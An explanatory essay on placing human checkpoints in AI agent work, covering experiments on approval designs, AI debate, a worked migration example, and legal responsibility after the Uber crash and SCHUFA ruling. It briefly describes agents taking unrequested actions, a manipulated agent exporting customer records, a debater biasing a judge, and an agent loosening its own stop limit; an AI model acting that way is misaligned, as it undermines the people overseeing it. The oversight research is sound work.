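A company that wants people to check an agent's work has to decide how many decisions to give them and at which points. Most experiments on people and AI don't help with this choice, because they compare people using an AI system to people or AI working alone, and the person usually makes one final decision. A few recent experiments vary where people take part, so they are more useful for placing decision points.

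### People with AI compared with either alone

*When combinations of humans and AI are useful* (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2024) combines 370 results from 106 experiments that appeared between January 2020 and June 2023. Each experiment measured the performance of people alone, AI alone and the two together. The differences below are in Hedges' g, the gap between two averages in standard deviations.

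People with AI did better than people alone, by 0.64. But they did worse than whichever was better alone, the people or the AI, by 0.23 (95% interval 0.07 to 0.39).

Combining people and AI beat either alone by 0.46 when people were better at the task, but fell short of the AI alone by 0.54 when the AI was better. Cabrera and colleagues found both patterns in two tasks that used the same interface and an equally accurate AI, which was right 73% of the time. In spotting fake hotel reviews, people were right 55% of the time alone and 69% with the AI. In classifying pictures of birds, they were right 81% of the time alone and 90% with the AI. Vaccaro and colleagues suggest that people who are better at a task are also better at judging when to overrule the AI.

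If so, a human decision will lower accuracy on more tasks as models improve, unless people learn where the models are still weak. The type of task also mattered. Human-AI combinations lost 0.27 when people chose among fixed options and gained 0.19 when they created something, such as text or an image. The gain could be due to chance, but the difference between the two kinds of task probably isn't.

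In more than 95% of the systems, a person made the final decision after receiving the AI's input, so the meta-analysis can't show whether several decision points would do better. Only three experiments divided the task in advance into parts for the person and parts for the machine. Their average gain was 0.22, but the interval runs from −0.42 to 0.87.

People may also have done poorly because they had no chance to learn. Berger, Burton and colleagues (2026), in *Human learning is an understudied but promising lever for boosting human–AI synergy*, examined the same 74 papers and found that only ten had conditions in which participants learned the correct answer after each case. A typical experiment had one session, 30 cases and no feedback. When participants saw the AI's explanations without feedback, the human and AI together did 0.31 worse than the better of the two alone. With both explanations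 and feedback, they did 0.30 better, although that estimate is uncertain. No experiment varied only the feedback, so other differences between the experiments could explain the different results.

The choice between one decision and many depends partly on feedback, because people learn from extra decisions only if they find out which ones were wrong. Someone who approves 50 commands a day may never learn that the twelfth caused a problem a week later.

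More recent chatbots haven't removed the gap between what a model can do and what people achieve with it. In a trial published in Nature Medicine in 2026, Bean and colleagues studied members of the public who used chatbots for medical decisions. The models did well alone, but the people using them did not. A conversation gives the user many chances to contribute, and that evidently isn't enough to close the gap, though the trial didn't vary the number of chances.

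### Taking part in the plan or in each step

*Plan-Then-Execute* (He, Demartini and Gadiraju, 2025) varied the stages at which people took part. In the study, 248 people used an agent for six everyday tasks in a simulation. The agent, based on GPT-3.5-turbo, wrote a plan and then turned each main step into an action, such as a payment. One group could edit the plan. Another could approve, correct or replace each action. A third could do both, and a fourth had to accept whatever the agent did.

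The table gives the share of tasks with a correct result, for all six tasks and for three that show different effects.

| What people could change | All tasks | Currency exchange | Alarm | Trip to Japan |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 54% | 0% | 95% | 6% |
| Each action | 53% | 0% | 89% | 23% |
| The plan | 47% | 10% | 75% | 3% |
| Both | 56% | 13% | 82% | 22% |

The differences across all tasks could be due to chance, but the averages combine opposite effects on different tasks. For the currency exchange, the agent's plan put two transactions into one step, but the agent could take only one action per step, so it missed one of them. People allowed to edit the plan could fix this, though few did. The alarm plan was correct from the start, so edits could only damage it, and success fell.

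The plan for the trip was also correct, but the agent often chose an itinerary that didn't match the request, which nobody could have discovered by reading the plan. People who were able to change the agent's actions could correct the choice, and they succeeded much more often.

Reviewing the plan therefore helps fix errors already in it, and reviewing each action helps fix errors that arise later. Either review can do harm when there is nothing to fix, because people also change things that were correct.

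People were also poor at recognising bad plans. He and colleagues asked participants whether they trusted each plan to lead to a correct result. Depending on the task and group, between 3% and 27% of answers were right for the three tasks with flawed plans, compared with 75% to 97% for the three with correct plans. This is what one would expect if most people trusted every plan that looked plausible.

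In a second analysis, He and colleagues left out the cases in which users had made the plan worse, and success rose to 58% for people who could change both the plan and the actions. That figure doesn't show how well plan editing works in practice, because a company that lets people edit plans also gets the bad edits. People who took part in both stages had a higher mental workload. The planner was GPT-3.5-turbo, which is now an old model, so the results might differ with a better one.

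This is close to a comparison of one decision point with several, because editing the plan is one decision and approving actions is a series of them. But the two groups also made different kinds of decisions. Experiments that change only the number of checkpoints still seem to be rare in 2026.

### Every action, automated review or written rules

Companies have chosen their approaches without much of this evidence. *Reframing LLM Agent Security as an Agent–Human Interaction Problem* (Wang, Li and Tian, 2026) examined 21 agent products as of April 2026. Of these, 16 let users limit where the agent could act, 15 asked for approval during the work, and 14 accepted written rules.

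Michael and Roesner (2026) tried five commercial agents in May and June 2026 for *How Agents Ask for Permission*. The agents tended either to ask users for permission very often or to let a model review actions in a way that users could barely see or control. For example, ChatGPT's chat mode required approval for every action that its permission settings covered, and the researchers found no way to approve actions in advance. In the agent mode, which controls a remote browser, they couldn't set any permissions for the browser.

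In *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?*, Yan (2026) compares three of the options. In the August 2026 experiment, 113 people from outside the software industry supervised an agent's simulated day. Eleven of the agent's 18 actions were necessary for the user's tasks. The other seven went beyond those tasks, such as reading bank transactions to help with a trip budget or buying a $25 airport lounge pass.

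The participants worked under one of three designs:

- **Approval of every action.** The person allowed or refused all 18.
- **Automated review.** A model allowed eight actions and passed the other ten to the person, including all seven unrequested ones.
- **User-written rules.** Before the day began, the person chose "allow", "ask" or "never" for each of four categories: spending money, sending or publishing information, deleting something and reading private information.

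| Design | People | Prompts per person | Unrequested actions blocked | Average time, including rule-writing |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Approval of every action | 34 | 18.0 | 59.6% | 142 seconds |
| Automated review | 44 | 10.0 | 53.9% | 120 seconds |
| User-written rules | 35 | 10.9 | 39.6% | 129 seconds |

Rules gave the weakest protection. After adjustment, the share of unrequested actions they blocked was 20.1 percentage points lower than with approval of every action (95% interval 8.1 to 32.1). The 14.5-point gap between rules and automated review was no longer statistically reliable after correction for multiple comparisons. Rules also didn't reliably save time over approving every action, though the time spent writing them would matter less over a longer period.

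The rules did little because most people didn't use them to settle anything. They chose "ask" for 114 of the 140 rules, which left the decision for later. Only 10 of 35 people chose "never" for reading private information, though it would have blocked every such action and none of them had been requested. Keeping the choice open was still reasonable, because people didn't know in advance which actions the rule would cover.

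When the agent asked, people with rules approved 67% of the unrequested actions, compared with 40% among people who reviewed every action. Selection could explain part of this difference, since people who had chosen "never" didn't see the prompts. But it can't explain the weaker protection overall. Of all unrequested actions, including those the rules blocked, 60% went ahead with rules and 40% with review of every action. Yan's experiment can't show why the rules protected people less.

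Yan also recruited extra people for the rules group after random assignment had ended. Without these recruits, the gap was 25 points, so they didn't cause it.

Automated review blocked nearly as much as requiring people to approve every action, and it showed each person eight fewer prompts. The test favoured automated review because the model referred every unrequested action to a person. Even so, people approved 46% of the unrequested actions they saw. Yan cites a benchmark in which automated permission systems missed some risky actions when the requests were deliberately ambiguous, and an action that the reviewer misses never reaches a person.

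These figures may overstate how often people made a mistake. Participants approved 98 of the 109 requests to call the airport and confirm a flight. The experiment counts those approvals as failures, but many users might welcome the call even if they hadn't asked for it. The experiment also had no real consequences for participants' money or data.

People reported similar levels of control in all three groups, so a company can't judge a permission system by asking users whether they feel in control. Yan suggests showing users examples of what a rule would cover and proposing narrower rules after repeated approvals. For example, someone who keeps approving messages to one colleague could allow all of those and still get a prompt for messages to anyone new.

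### Decisions that are expensive to reverse later

A company can also reserve human decisions for the steps where a late change of mind would be most disruptive. Zhu, Wang and Zhang (2026), in *pAI-Econ-claude*, used this principle to build a system for developing economic theory. Several AI agents define a problem, choose a type of model, derive results and look for counterexamples. Each stage leaves a written record that the researcher can inspect.

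The researcher must personally choose the equilibrium concept, the rule for which outcomes count as stable when everyone responds to everyone else. Every later result depends on that choice, so a mistake in it invalidates them all. An exaggerated interpretation can be corrected at the end, so the system doesn't need to stop for the researcher to settle it. The system also has other scheduled reviews, and it pauses if any of its nine automated checks finds a problem. Those checks can find errors but can't certify that a result is right, because the model running them may make the same kinds of mistake.

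Zhu and colleagues compared the system with ordinary use of the same model on five tasks. Two evaluators who didn't know which method produced each paper preferred the system's paper in four of the five. The average severity of failures fell from 1.58 to 1.16, and the average usefulness rating rose from 2.60 to 3.10.

The largest gain came in a task on nutrition labels, where one check rejected a false assumption that the market was a monopoly and another led to the correction of a false claim about welfare. In a task on education and skills, both evaluators preferred the ordinary version. The new system oversimplified the economic mechanism and did not fix the main formal errors.

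Five tasks are too few to rule out chance, since a coin tossed five times lands heads at least four times in about 19% of attempts. The new system also differed from ordinary use in its stages, records and automated checks as well as in its human decisions, so we can't tell from the comparison how much the placement of those decisions contributed. The principle is plausible and fits the fact that problems found late are harder to fix, but nobody has yet tested it against placing the same number of human decisions at other steps.

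### Debate as a way to need fewer human judgments

Some work is so long that a person cannot examine even its most important steps. In AI debate, which Irving and colleagues formalised in 2018, two AI systems argue about a claim, and a judge with far fewer resources decides which is right. The debaters narrow their disagreement until it is small enough for the judge to check.

*When Honesty is Not Enough in AI Debate* analyses a version by Brown-Cohen and colleagues from 2024. Suppose a long calculation ends in yes or no, and some of its steps require human judgement. Debater A claims that the answer is yes with a probability of at least two thirds. The debate then works like this:

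1. A states how likely the next step is to produce a 1 instead of a 0.
2. B accepts this number or challenges it.
3. If B accepts, the two debaters jointly generate a random number that settles the step according to A's probability, and they move on.
4. If B challenges, the judge samples the disputed step many times, using human answers if the step needs them. B wins if A's number is too far from the average, and A wins if it is close enough.
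5. If B never challenges, the judge accepts the result of the last step.

The judge therefore examines at most one step, even if the calculation has a million. If A's claim is true, A has a strategy that wins with a probability of at least two thirds, whatever B does. The number of samples for the disputed step is

r = 192d² log 100, where d is 150K rounded up

K measures how much small changes in the human answers can affect the final result. The formula doesn't include the length of the calculation, but with K = 1 it requires more than 19 million samples, so its constants are useful for a mathematical proof but impractical for a human judge.

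The method also depends on B noticing the error. If both debaters have the same blind spot, B won't challenge the faulty step and the judge won't examine it.

The analysis from September 2026 adds a different limit, which is that a correct verdict doesn't determine what else the judge learns from the debate. Several honest arguments may be good enough to win, and a debater can choose among them for reasons unrelated to the verdict. If the question is whether a company's budget adds up, a debater could prove that it does with examples that all make one supplier look expensive. The verdict would be right, but the judge might then treat that supplier unfairly in the next decision.

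In the mathematical model, a small bias in each round can leave A with an acceptable chance of winning, while the total information the bias conveys grows in proportion to the number of rounds. The proposed remedy is for B to look for persistent bias across several rounds as well as errors in a single round. This gives the judge more work and addresses only the kind of bias in the model. The results are theoretical, so they show that such influence is possible, but not how often real debaters would attempt it or how strongly people would react.

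### Whether an approval step removes failures or changes their form

Wang and colleagues found every failure mode at both levels of autonomy. They argue that a company that lowers an agent's autonomy only exchanges one form of failure for another. They add that an approval step can also fail, or be missing for the one action that matters. At a financial firm, someone used a routine-sounding request to make an agent export 45,000 customer records, and the agent didn't need approval to do it.

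Some forms of failure are less harmful than others, since bad advice is usually easier to correct than a bad action. Wang and colleagues accept this. They object to treating a checkpoint as complete protection, not to having one.

Harm can still be severe when a system has less autonomy. A chatbot told a 76-year-old man with cognitive impairment that it was real and gave him an address where they could meet. He died while trying to travel there. The chatbot had only produced text, and the man acted on it himself.

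Reported incidents also can't show how many failures an approval step prevents. In Yan's experiment, people who were asked to approve each action blocked about 60% of the unrequested ones, all of which would have gone ahead without a prompt. They also refused about 6% of the necessary actions. Whether an approval step is worthwhile depends on how much harm an unrequested action does compared with refusing a necessary one, which is a reason to place approval steps where a wrong action would do the most harm.

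### Three human decisions in a 20-step migration

Suppose a company has an agent move its customer records from an old database to a new one. The work has 20 steps, and an employee has one hour for decisions. That allows three minutes per decision if the employee makes one at every step, or 20 minutes if the employee makes only three.

| Steps | Work |
|---|---|
| 1–3 | List the old fields, count the records, find duplicates |
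| **4** | **Decide what each old field means in the new database** |
| 5–9 | Write the conversion program, create the new database, convert a sample, test it, fix the program |
| 10–11 | Back up the old database, test the backup |
| 12–14 | Convert all the records, compare the totals, test who has access |
| 15–16 | Run both systems side by side, compare their results |
| **17** | **Switch customers to the new system** |
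| 18–19 | Watch for errors, move the remaining reports |
| **20** | **Delete the old database and its backups** |

A formula helps to choose the three. Let e be the chance of a serious mistake at a step, c the chance that the employee catches it there, and L the loss this prevents. The expected benefit of a decision is e × c × L, before subtracting the employee's time and any false corrections. The figures below are made up, but a company could replace them with its own estimates.

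| Step | e | c | L | Expected benefit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4. Meaning of the fields | 20% | 60% | €50,000 | €6,000 |
| 12. Converting all the records | 5% | 20% | €2,000 | €20 |
| 14. Access test | 2% | 20% | €500,000 | €2,000 |
| 17. Switching customers | 5% | 50% | €200,000 | €5,000 |
| 20. Deleting the old data | 1% | 70% | €2,000,000 | €14,000 |

**Step 4** needs a person because the agent may not be able to find the answer in the data. An account marked "closed" might belong to a customer who has left or to one who has paid a bill. Larwood, Sutton and Cockburn (2025), in *Left shifting analysis of Human-Autonomous Team interactions to analyse risks of autonomy*, recommend tracing each possible failure back to its causes and forward to its effects. Here the cause could be outdated documentation. The agent would write both the conversion program and its tests from the same wrong definition,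 so the tests would pass, and the company might discover the mistake only when it billed the wrong people.

The employee should see a few real records for each doubtful field and choose between its possible meanings. Asking the employee to approve a finished plan would be less useful, because people in the experiment by He and colleagues usually trusted flawed plans.

Step 17 is the last point at which the company can easily go back, because once customers use the new system, they create records that the old one doesn't have. By this step, the employee can see the totals, the results of both systems and the access test. The employee should also have the option of switching a small group of customers first, because someone who can only continue or stop may feel pressure to continue.

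**Step 20** has the lowest chance of a mistake, but reviewing it has the highest expected benefit because nobody can recover the data afterwards. That benefit would fall from €14,000 to €1,000 if the employee approved by habit and caught only 5% of mistakes. The agent shouldn't have permission to delete the database before this decision, and someone other than the person who ran the migration should approve it. The approver could also keep the old data for another three months, if the company may legally do so.

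The access test matters more than converting the records, even though the conversion is the largest step. The old database stays intact and the agent can run the conversion again, and software can compare millions of totals better than a person can. A person reading the access settings might easily miss a fault, so the agent can instead try to open records from an account that should have no access, and the employee can consider the result at step 17.

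The remaining 17 steps don't need a scheduled decision, but some need a rule for stopping. For example, if the totals at step 13 differ by even one record, the agent should pause and show the employee which record is missing. The employee has to set that limit before the work begins. The agent must not be able to change it, because it could then loosen the limit to get past a failed test.

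## Who is responsible after many shared decisions

Suppose three months after the migration, the company bills 400 former customers because the employee chose the wrong meaning for "closed" at step 4. The agent had asked the question, offered two possible meanings and picked the sample records, and it wrote the conversion program after the employee chose. Since all of this is on record, the company can explain the wrong bills more easily than if the agent had worked alone, but it may still struggle to say who is responsible for them.

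Chiodo and colleagues argue that more human decision points make a process easier to explain but make responsibility for the result harder to assign. They call this trade-off "unavoidable".

### The argument for a trade-off

A longer chain of real queries explains a result better because, as in the credit-scoring example, each question reveals part of the machine's intermediate work. But it also mixes the two parties' contributions, because the person's answers change what the machine does next and the machine's questions change how the person sees the case. If harm results after many rounds, nobody may be able to tell which answer or computation led to it. This can create a responsibility gap, in which nobody can clearly identify a person or organisation answerable for the harm.

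The person's part is easier to describe with trivial monitoring or an endpoint action. Chiodo and colleagues count only two human decisions, one at the start about whether to use the system and one at the end about whether and how to use its output. It is clear what the person did, even though it may not be clear what the machine did in between.

This argument doesn't justify the word "unavoidable". The mathematics defines the setups but includes no measure of explanation or responsibility, so it can't prove a necessary trade-off between them. In an appendix, Chiodo and colleagues claim only that logs may not be enough to determine what effect a person's answers had.

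Tracing becomes hard when later questions depend on earlier answers, not simply when there are many decision points. The route planner's twenty yes-or-no questions leave a record that explains the route in detail, and because the questions are fixed, anyone can change one answer, keep the other nineteen and compute the new route.

### What a replay can show

Suppose a bank employee answers several questions from a system about each business loan, and the bank wrongly refuses a loan to a florist. The first question was whether the florist's income was seasonal, and the employee answered no. The bank has saved the model, the data and the whole exchange, so it can restart the system at that question and change the answer to yes.

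Because the model's output varies, the bank has to run the system many times with each answer and compare the results:

effect of the answer = P(refusal | "no") − P(refusal | "yes")

If the system refuses the loan in 80 of 100 runs after "no" and in 30 of 100 after "yes", answering "no" raised the risk of refusal by about 50 percentage points. At most 30 of the 80 refusals would have happened after "yes" too, so at least 50 of them, or 62.5%, depended on the answer. English civil courts normally require a cause to be more likely than not, which 62.5% would meet, although judges can be wary of purely statistical proof.

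The calculation becomes less certain if the employee has to answer again later. After the employee answered "no", the system asked whether rent payments could stand in for a missing credit history. If the employee had answered "yes", it might have asked about the florist's three best months, a question the employee never saw. In the notation for involved interaction, changing a₁ produces a new question q₂, and the rerun needs the person's answer f(q₂). The log contains f only for the questions the system asked.

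The bank can fill this gap in several ways:

- It can reuse the recorded answers. This isolates the effect of the first answer on the machine, but it works only as long as the later questions stay the same.
- It can ask the employee now. She knows that the refusal was a mistake, so hindsight may influence her.
- It can ask other loan officers who don't know the outcome. Their answers show what a competent person would probably have said, not what this employee would have said.

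Asking other loan officers may be good enough for a court, since judges often compare a person's conduct with that of a reasonable person in the same position. But no method can determine how the conversation would have continued.

Changing one answer at a time can also make it seem that no one contributed to a failure. Suppose a payment needs approval from two of three managers, and all three approve a fraudulent one. The payment would still have gone ahead if any one of them had refused. *Unravelling Responsibility for AI* (Porter, Ryan and colleagues, 2023) recommends counting something as a cause if it is a necessary element of a set of conditions that is sufficient for the result. By this test, all three managers contributed, because any two approvals are sufficient and each is necessary to its pair. A replay can detect this only by changing several answers together, which quickly becomes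 impractical in a long exchange.

The trade-off therefore exists in exchanges where both sides adapt, but a company can reduce it by keeping full records and making sure each decision can be changed separately. At step 4 of the migration, for example, it could correct the meaning of "closed", rerun the conversion and see whether the wrong bills disappear.

Even a perfect replay only identifies causes. Porter and colleagues distinguish causal responsibility from three other kinds: the duties attached to a role, legal liability and moral responsibility. Blaming people or holding them liable is usually fair only if they contributed to the harm, but contributing isn't enough. If the florist's application described the income as steady, the employee's "no" helped cause the refusal, but it wasn't her fault.

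### The Uber crash

The death of Elaine Herzberg suggests that responsibility can be unclear even when there are few decision points. The Uber test car hit her in March 2018 as she pushed a bicycle across a road in Tempe, Arizona. Chiodo and colleagues class the setup as trivial monitoring. One operator, Rafaela Vasquez, sat at the wheel to take over if the automated driving system failed, and sensors and cameras recorded the trip.

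The NTSB, the US agency that investigates transport accidents, reconstructed the last seconds.

| Seconds before impact | Automated driving system | Operator |
|---|---|---|
| 5.6 | Detects Herzberg but classifies her as a vehicle | Has just looked down |
| 5.2 to 2.5 | Switches between "vehicle", "other" and "bicycle", and doesn't predict that she will cross the car's path | Looking down |
| 1.5 | Finds her partly in the car's lane and plans to steer around her | Looking down |
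| 1.2 | Recognises an emergency and suppresses braking for one second, without an alert | Looks up about one second before impact |
| 0.2 | Sounds an alert and plans a gradual slowdown | Looking at the road |
| 0.02 | Disengages as the operator takes over | Takes the steering wheel |

Chiodo and colleagues are right that the warning 0.2 seconds before impact was useless, because the car was travelling at about 40 miles per hour and was less than four metres from Herzberg. But their account leaves out the one second during which the car suppressed braking. Uber had designed this delay because it worried that false alarms would make the car brake violently.

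The NTSB estimated that, even without the warning, an attentive operator would have had two to four seconds to notice Herzberg and start braking in time. Vasquez, the operator, had spent 34% of the driving time on public roads looking down towards where she had put her phone, which was streaming a television show. Her lawyers said she was looking at a work messaging program on another phone.

Chiodo and colleagues list fatigue among the failures, but the NTSB ruled it out and attributed the distraction to automation complacency, the tendency to monitor a system less closely when it rarely fails. Earlier in the trip, Vasquez took over within three seconds when the system signaled that it was disengaging.

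Uber had weakened several other protections. It had switched off the Volvo's own emergency braking whenever its automated system was driving, and about five months before the crash it had cut the number of operators per car from two to one. Supervisors rarely looked at the recordings that could have shown operators using their phones. The software also did not account for pedestrians crossing away from a crosswalk.

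Investigators could test some of these factors by simulating the crash. Volvo modeled 20 variations of Herzberg's movements with its own braking system switched on. The simulated car avoided her in 17 and hit her at less than 10 miles per hour in the other three. According to Fortune (2019), Uber told investigators that its revised software would have started braking more than four seconds before the original impact.

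Volvo's simulation assumed ideal sensors and a pedestrian who kept walking in a straight line at a constant speed. Those assumptions are reasonable for a few seconds on a road. A replay of a long conversation would need far stronger assumptions, because both parties could react to every change.

The evidence therefore points to several causes, but prosecutors charged Vasquez with negligent homicide and declined to charge Uber. Newsday's *The backup driver in the 1st death by a fully autonomous car* (2023) reports that she pleaded guilty to endangerment and received three years of supervised probation. The prosecutor told the judge that Vasquez had "one job and one job only", while her lawyer argued that Uber should share the blame.

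Chiodo and colleagues write that both criminal and civil liability fell on the operator and that the law didn't hold the company accountable in any form. The claim about civil liability seems wrong, because Arizona State Law Journal's *Navigating Autonomous Vehicles Levels* says that Uber quickly settled with Herzberg's family. The settlement means that the operator wasn't the only one to face a claim, though it isn't a court finding of fault.

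### The moral crumple zone

In 2019, the researcher Madeleine Clare Elish used the term "moral crumple zone" for a person who takes the blame for a system they barely controlled. A car's crumple zone absorbs the force of a crash to protect the people inside, but a person who takes the blame in this way protects the technology and the company behind it.

Htin's *Redefining the Standard of Human Oversight for AI Negligence* gives Vasquez as an example and also describes the position of social workers who use predictive software. People blame them for ignoring the data if they override the software and a tragedy follows, or for discrimination if they follow it and it discriminates.

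Vasquez fits the description only partly, because she could probably have prevented the crash by watching the road. But Uber had given her a task that people are known to do badly. The NTSB found that the company had not adequately recognised the risk of complacency or developed effective measures against it. Blaming Vasquez for watching her phone is consistent with blaming Uber for relying so heavily on a safeguard it hardly supervised. Porter and colleagues warn that holding responsible only the person closest to the harm can be scapegoating.

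More decision points could make this problem worse. If an employee approves 50 steps, the log shows 50 approvals in her name, and the company can present them as considered decisions even if she had no time to read the requests. An engineer can be blamed in a similar way for what an agent did with his access, as in the Amazon outage. To judge such cases fairly, investigators need to know what the screen showed, how much time the person had, and whether refusing would have stopped anything.

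### SCHUFA and the decision before the decision

Responsibility can also be lost when a decision is split between two companies. SCHUFA, a German credit agency, calculates how likely people are to do things such as repay a loan, and supplies these scores to lenders. One lender refused a woman a loan after receiving negative information about her from SCHUFA. She asked the agency to give her its data on her and delete entries she considered wrong. According to the CJEU's *Judgment of the Court (First Chamber)* (2023), SCHUFA told her the score and outlined its method but kept the individual factors and their weights secret. It added that the lenders made the actual decisions.

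The case reached an administrative court in Wiesbaden, which saw a gap in the law. If only the lender's refusal counted as a decision, SCHUFA wouldn't have to explain the score. The lender couldn't explain it because it didn't know how SCHUFA had calculated it. The court asked the CJEU, the EU's highest court, how to interpret Article 22 of the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), which restricts fully automated decisions about people.

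The CJEU ruled that calculating a credit score is an automated decision if a lender "draws strongly" on the score when deciding whether to enter into, carry out or end a contract. A narrower reading would have made Article 22 easy to get around, according to *CJEU rules that a credit score constitutes automated decision making*, a summary by the law firm A&O Shearman.

Chiodo and colleagues read the judgment as a ruling about human oversight. They say that the bank seemed to be making the final decision, but its role had become trivial monitoring because it simply passed on the score, and that the court found SCHUFA had violated the GDPR. The judgment supports the broader point that a human step after the score doesn't necessarily take the scoring outside Article 22.

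Their reading goes too far in other respects. The CJEU treated the earlier step of calculating the score as the automated decision, and didn't set out a test for different kinds of human oversight. It also didn't find a violation, since automated decisions can be legal if national law authorises them and provides suitable safeguards. As A&O Shearman notes, it left the Wiesbaden court to examine whether German law provided a valid basis.

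Chiodo and colleagues also suggest that SCHUFA could have avoided the problem with an involved interaction, for example by asking the bank whether an applicant's postcode was relevant. That might have helped if the bank had considered each answer and the answers had affected the result. But the test under the ruling is how strongly the lender relies on the score, however many questions its staff answered beforehand.

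The SCHUFA judgment shows that a court can assign duties without tracing every influence on a result. SCHUFA's score usually determined whether a lender would offer a contract and on what terms, and only SCHUFA could explain the score. The same approach would be less useful in an exchange where twenty contributions each mattered a little.

### The law in October 2026

Three sets of rules in the EU and the UK deal with human involvement in automated decisions.

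| Rule | Status in October 2026 | Required human role |
|---|---|---|
| EU GDPR, Article 22 | In force | Enough real influence that the decision isn't solely automated, unless an exception applies |
| EU AI Act, Article 14 | Not yet applicable to high-risk systems | Effective oversight while the system is in use |
| UK GDPR, Articles 22A to 22D | In force since February 2026 | "Meaningful human involvement", or safeguards if there is none |

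Article 22 of the GDPR covers solely automated decisions that have legal or similarly significant effects on a person. Companies may make these decisions if they are necessary for a contract, authorised by law or based on the person's explicit consent. When a company relies on a contract or consent, it must at least let the person obtain human intervention, give their view and contest the decision. This can add a decision point after the result, but the article doesn't regulate how many come before it.

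Article 14 of the EU AI Act requires developers to design high-risk systems, which include many credit-scoring systems, so that people can oversee them effectively. Overseers must be able to understand the system's limits, disregard or reverse its output, and stop it. These duties were due to apply from August 2026, but an amending law, the Digital Omnibus, postponed them. The National Law Review reported in July 2026 that they will now apply from 2 December 2027 for uses listed in the Act, such as credit scoring and recruitment, and from 2 August 2028 for AI in regulated products such as medical devices.

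The UK's Data (Use and Access) Act 2025 replaced the UK version of Article 22. A decision now counts as solely automated if no human was meaningfully involved in making it. Anyone assessing this must consider, among other things, how far the decision relied on profiling, which means using personal data to evaluate or predict someone's behaviour. The UK now generally permits significant automated decisions with safeguards, although stricter limits apply to sensitive data such as health records. Part of the analysis by Chiodo and colleagues is therefore out of date, because it describes the older UK rule, which generally prohibited such decisions.

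None of these rules distinguishes one decision point from many. The AI Act comes closest with its rule on identifying people remotely from their faces or other physical features, which generally requires two people to verify a match separately before anyone acts on it. That rule sets how many people must check one result but doesn't address how many decisions led to it.

Chiodo and colleagues want data protection authorities to recommend at least an endpoint action and preferably an involved interaction. Guidance that distinguished between these setups would make it harder to pass off a stop button as human control. But regulators would also have to check whether the answers affect results, since a required number of questions would be easy to meet with pointless or unread ones.

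### Sharing liability by contribution to risk

If nobody can determine which decision caused a harm, a court could divide the cost according to how much each party increased the risk. Chiodo and colleagues take this idea from UK cases about mesothelioma, a cancer caused by asbestos. Several employers had exposed some of the workers, and doctors couldn't tell which exposure had caused the disease. Under the usual rules, each employer could have escaped liability by pointing to the others.

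The House of Lords, then the UK's highest court, decided in 2002 that it was enough for an employer to have materially increased the risk. In 2006, it limited each employer's liability to a share, which courts could base on the length of exposure:

employer's share = time exposed at that employer ÷ total time exposed

On a £200,000 claim, an employer responsible for 30% of the exposure would owe £60,000. If the other employers had gone out of business, the victim would receive nothing more. Parliament changed this in the Compensation Act 2006, which allows a victim to recover the full £200,000 from one liable employer. That employer can then seek contributions from the others.

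In a human-AI exchange, this approach could make a developer pay for a badly biased model and an employer pay for overworking its reviewers, without proof of which one caused the particular harm. Victims would be less likely to go uncompensated, and companies would have a reason to reduce the risks they control.

The legal scholar Jonathan Morgan criticised the new approach in the asbestos rulings in 2003 because the judges had relied on public policy instead of legal principle. Chiodo and colleagues reply that there are similar policy reasons to protect people from becoming scapegoats. But the employers in the asbestos cases had breached their duties to the workers, and only the cause of the disease was uncertain. After a long exchange with an AI system, it may also be unclear whether anyone did anything wrong.

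Measuring each party's contribution is harder too. The courts could use years of exposure as a common unit, but no such unit exists for comparing a confusing screen with a tired reviewer. Counting decisions would be a poor substitute, because an employee who answered twenty questions could end up with most of the liability.

Risks can also multiply instead of adding up. Suppose a normal model makes a serious error in 1% of cases, and a reviewer with a normal workload misses 30% of these errors. A developer supplies a worse model with a 4% error rate, and the employer doubles the reviewer's workload, so that she misses 60%. (These figures are invented.)

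| Situation | Chance that an error gets through |
|---|---|
| Normal model, normal workload | 0.3% |
| Worse model only | 1.2% |
| Heavier workload only | 0.6% |
| Both | 2.4% |

The two changes together add 2.1 percentage points of risk. The worse model alone would have added 0.9 points and the heavier workload alone 0.3. The remaining 0.9 points arise only when both changes are present, and the principle that each party should pay for the risk it contributes doesn't determine who should pay for them. A court could split that liability equally or in proportion to the separate effects, but it would have to justify the choice on other grounds.

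Another approach is to make it easier for victims to prove their case. Htin points to the EU's new Product Liability Directive, which lets a court presume that a product caused the harm if technical complexity makes proof excessively difficult. The victim still has to show the link is likely, and the company can present evidence against it. The directive applies to products that companies put on the market after 9 December 2026. It covers harm such as injury and property damage, so it wouldn't help the florist who lost a loan.

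A presumption also gives companies a reason to keep the records needed for a replay. Under pure risk-sharing, a company that had clearly caused the harm might pay less if it lost the log, because the court would then divide the cost among everyone who had added to the risk. Courts could remove this incentive by dividing liability only when the parties have kept proper records and the cause is still uncertain.
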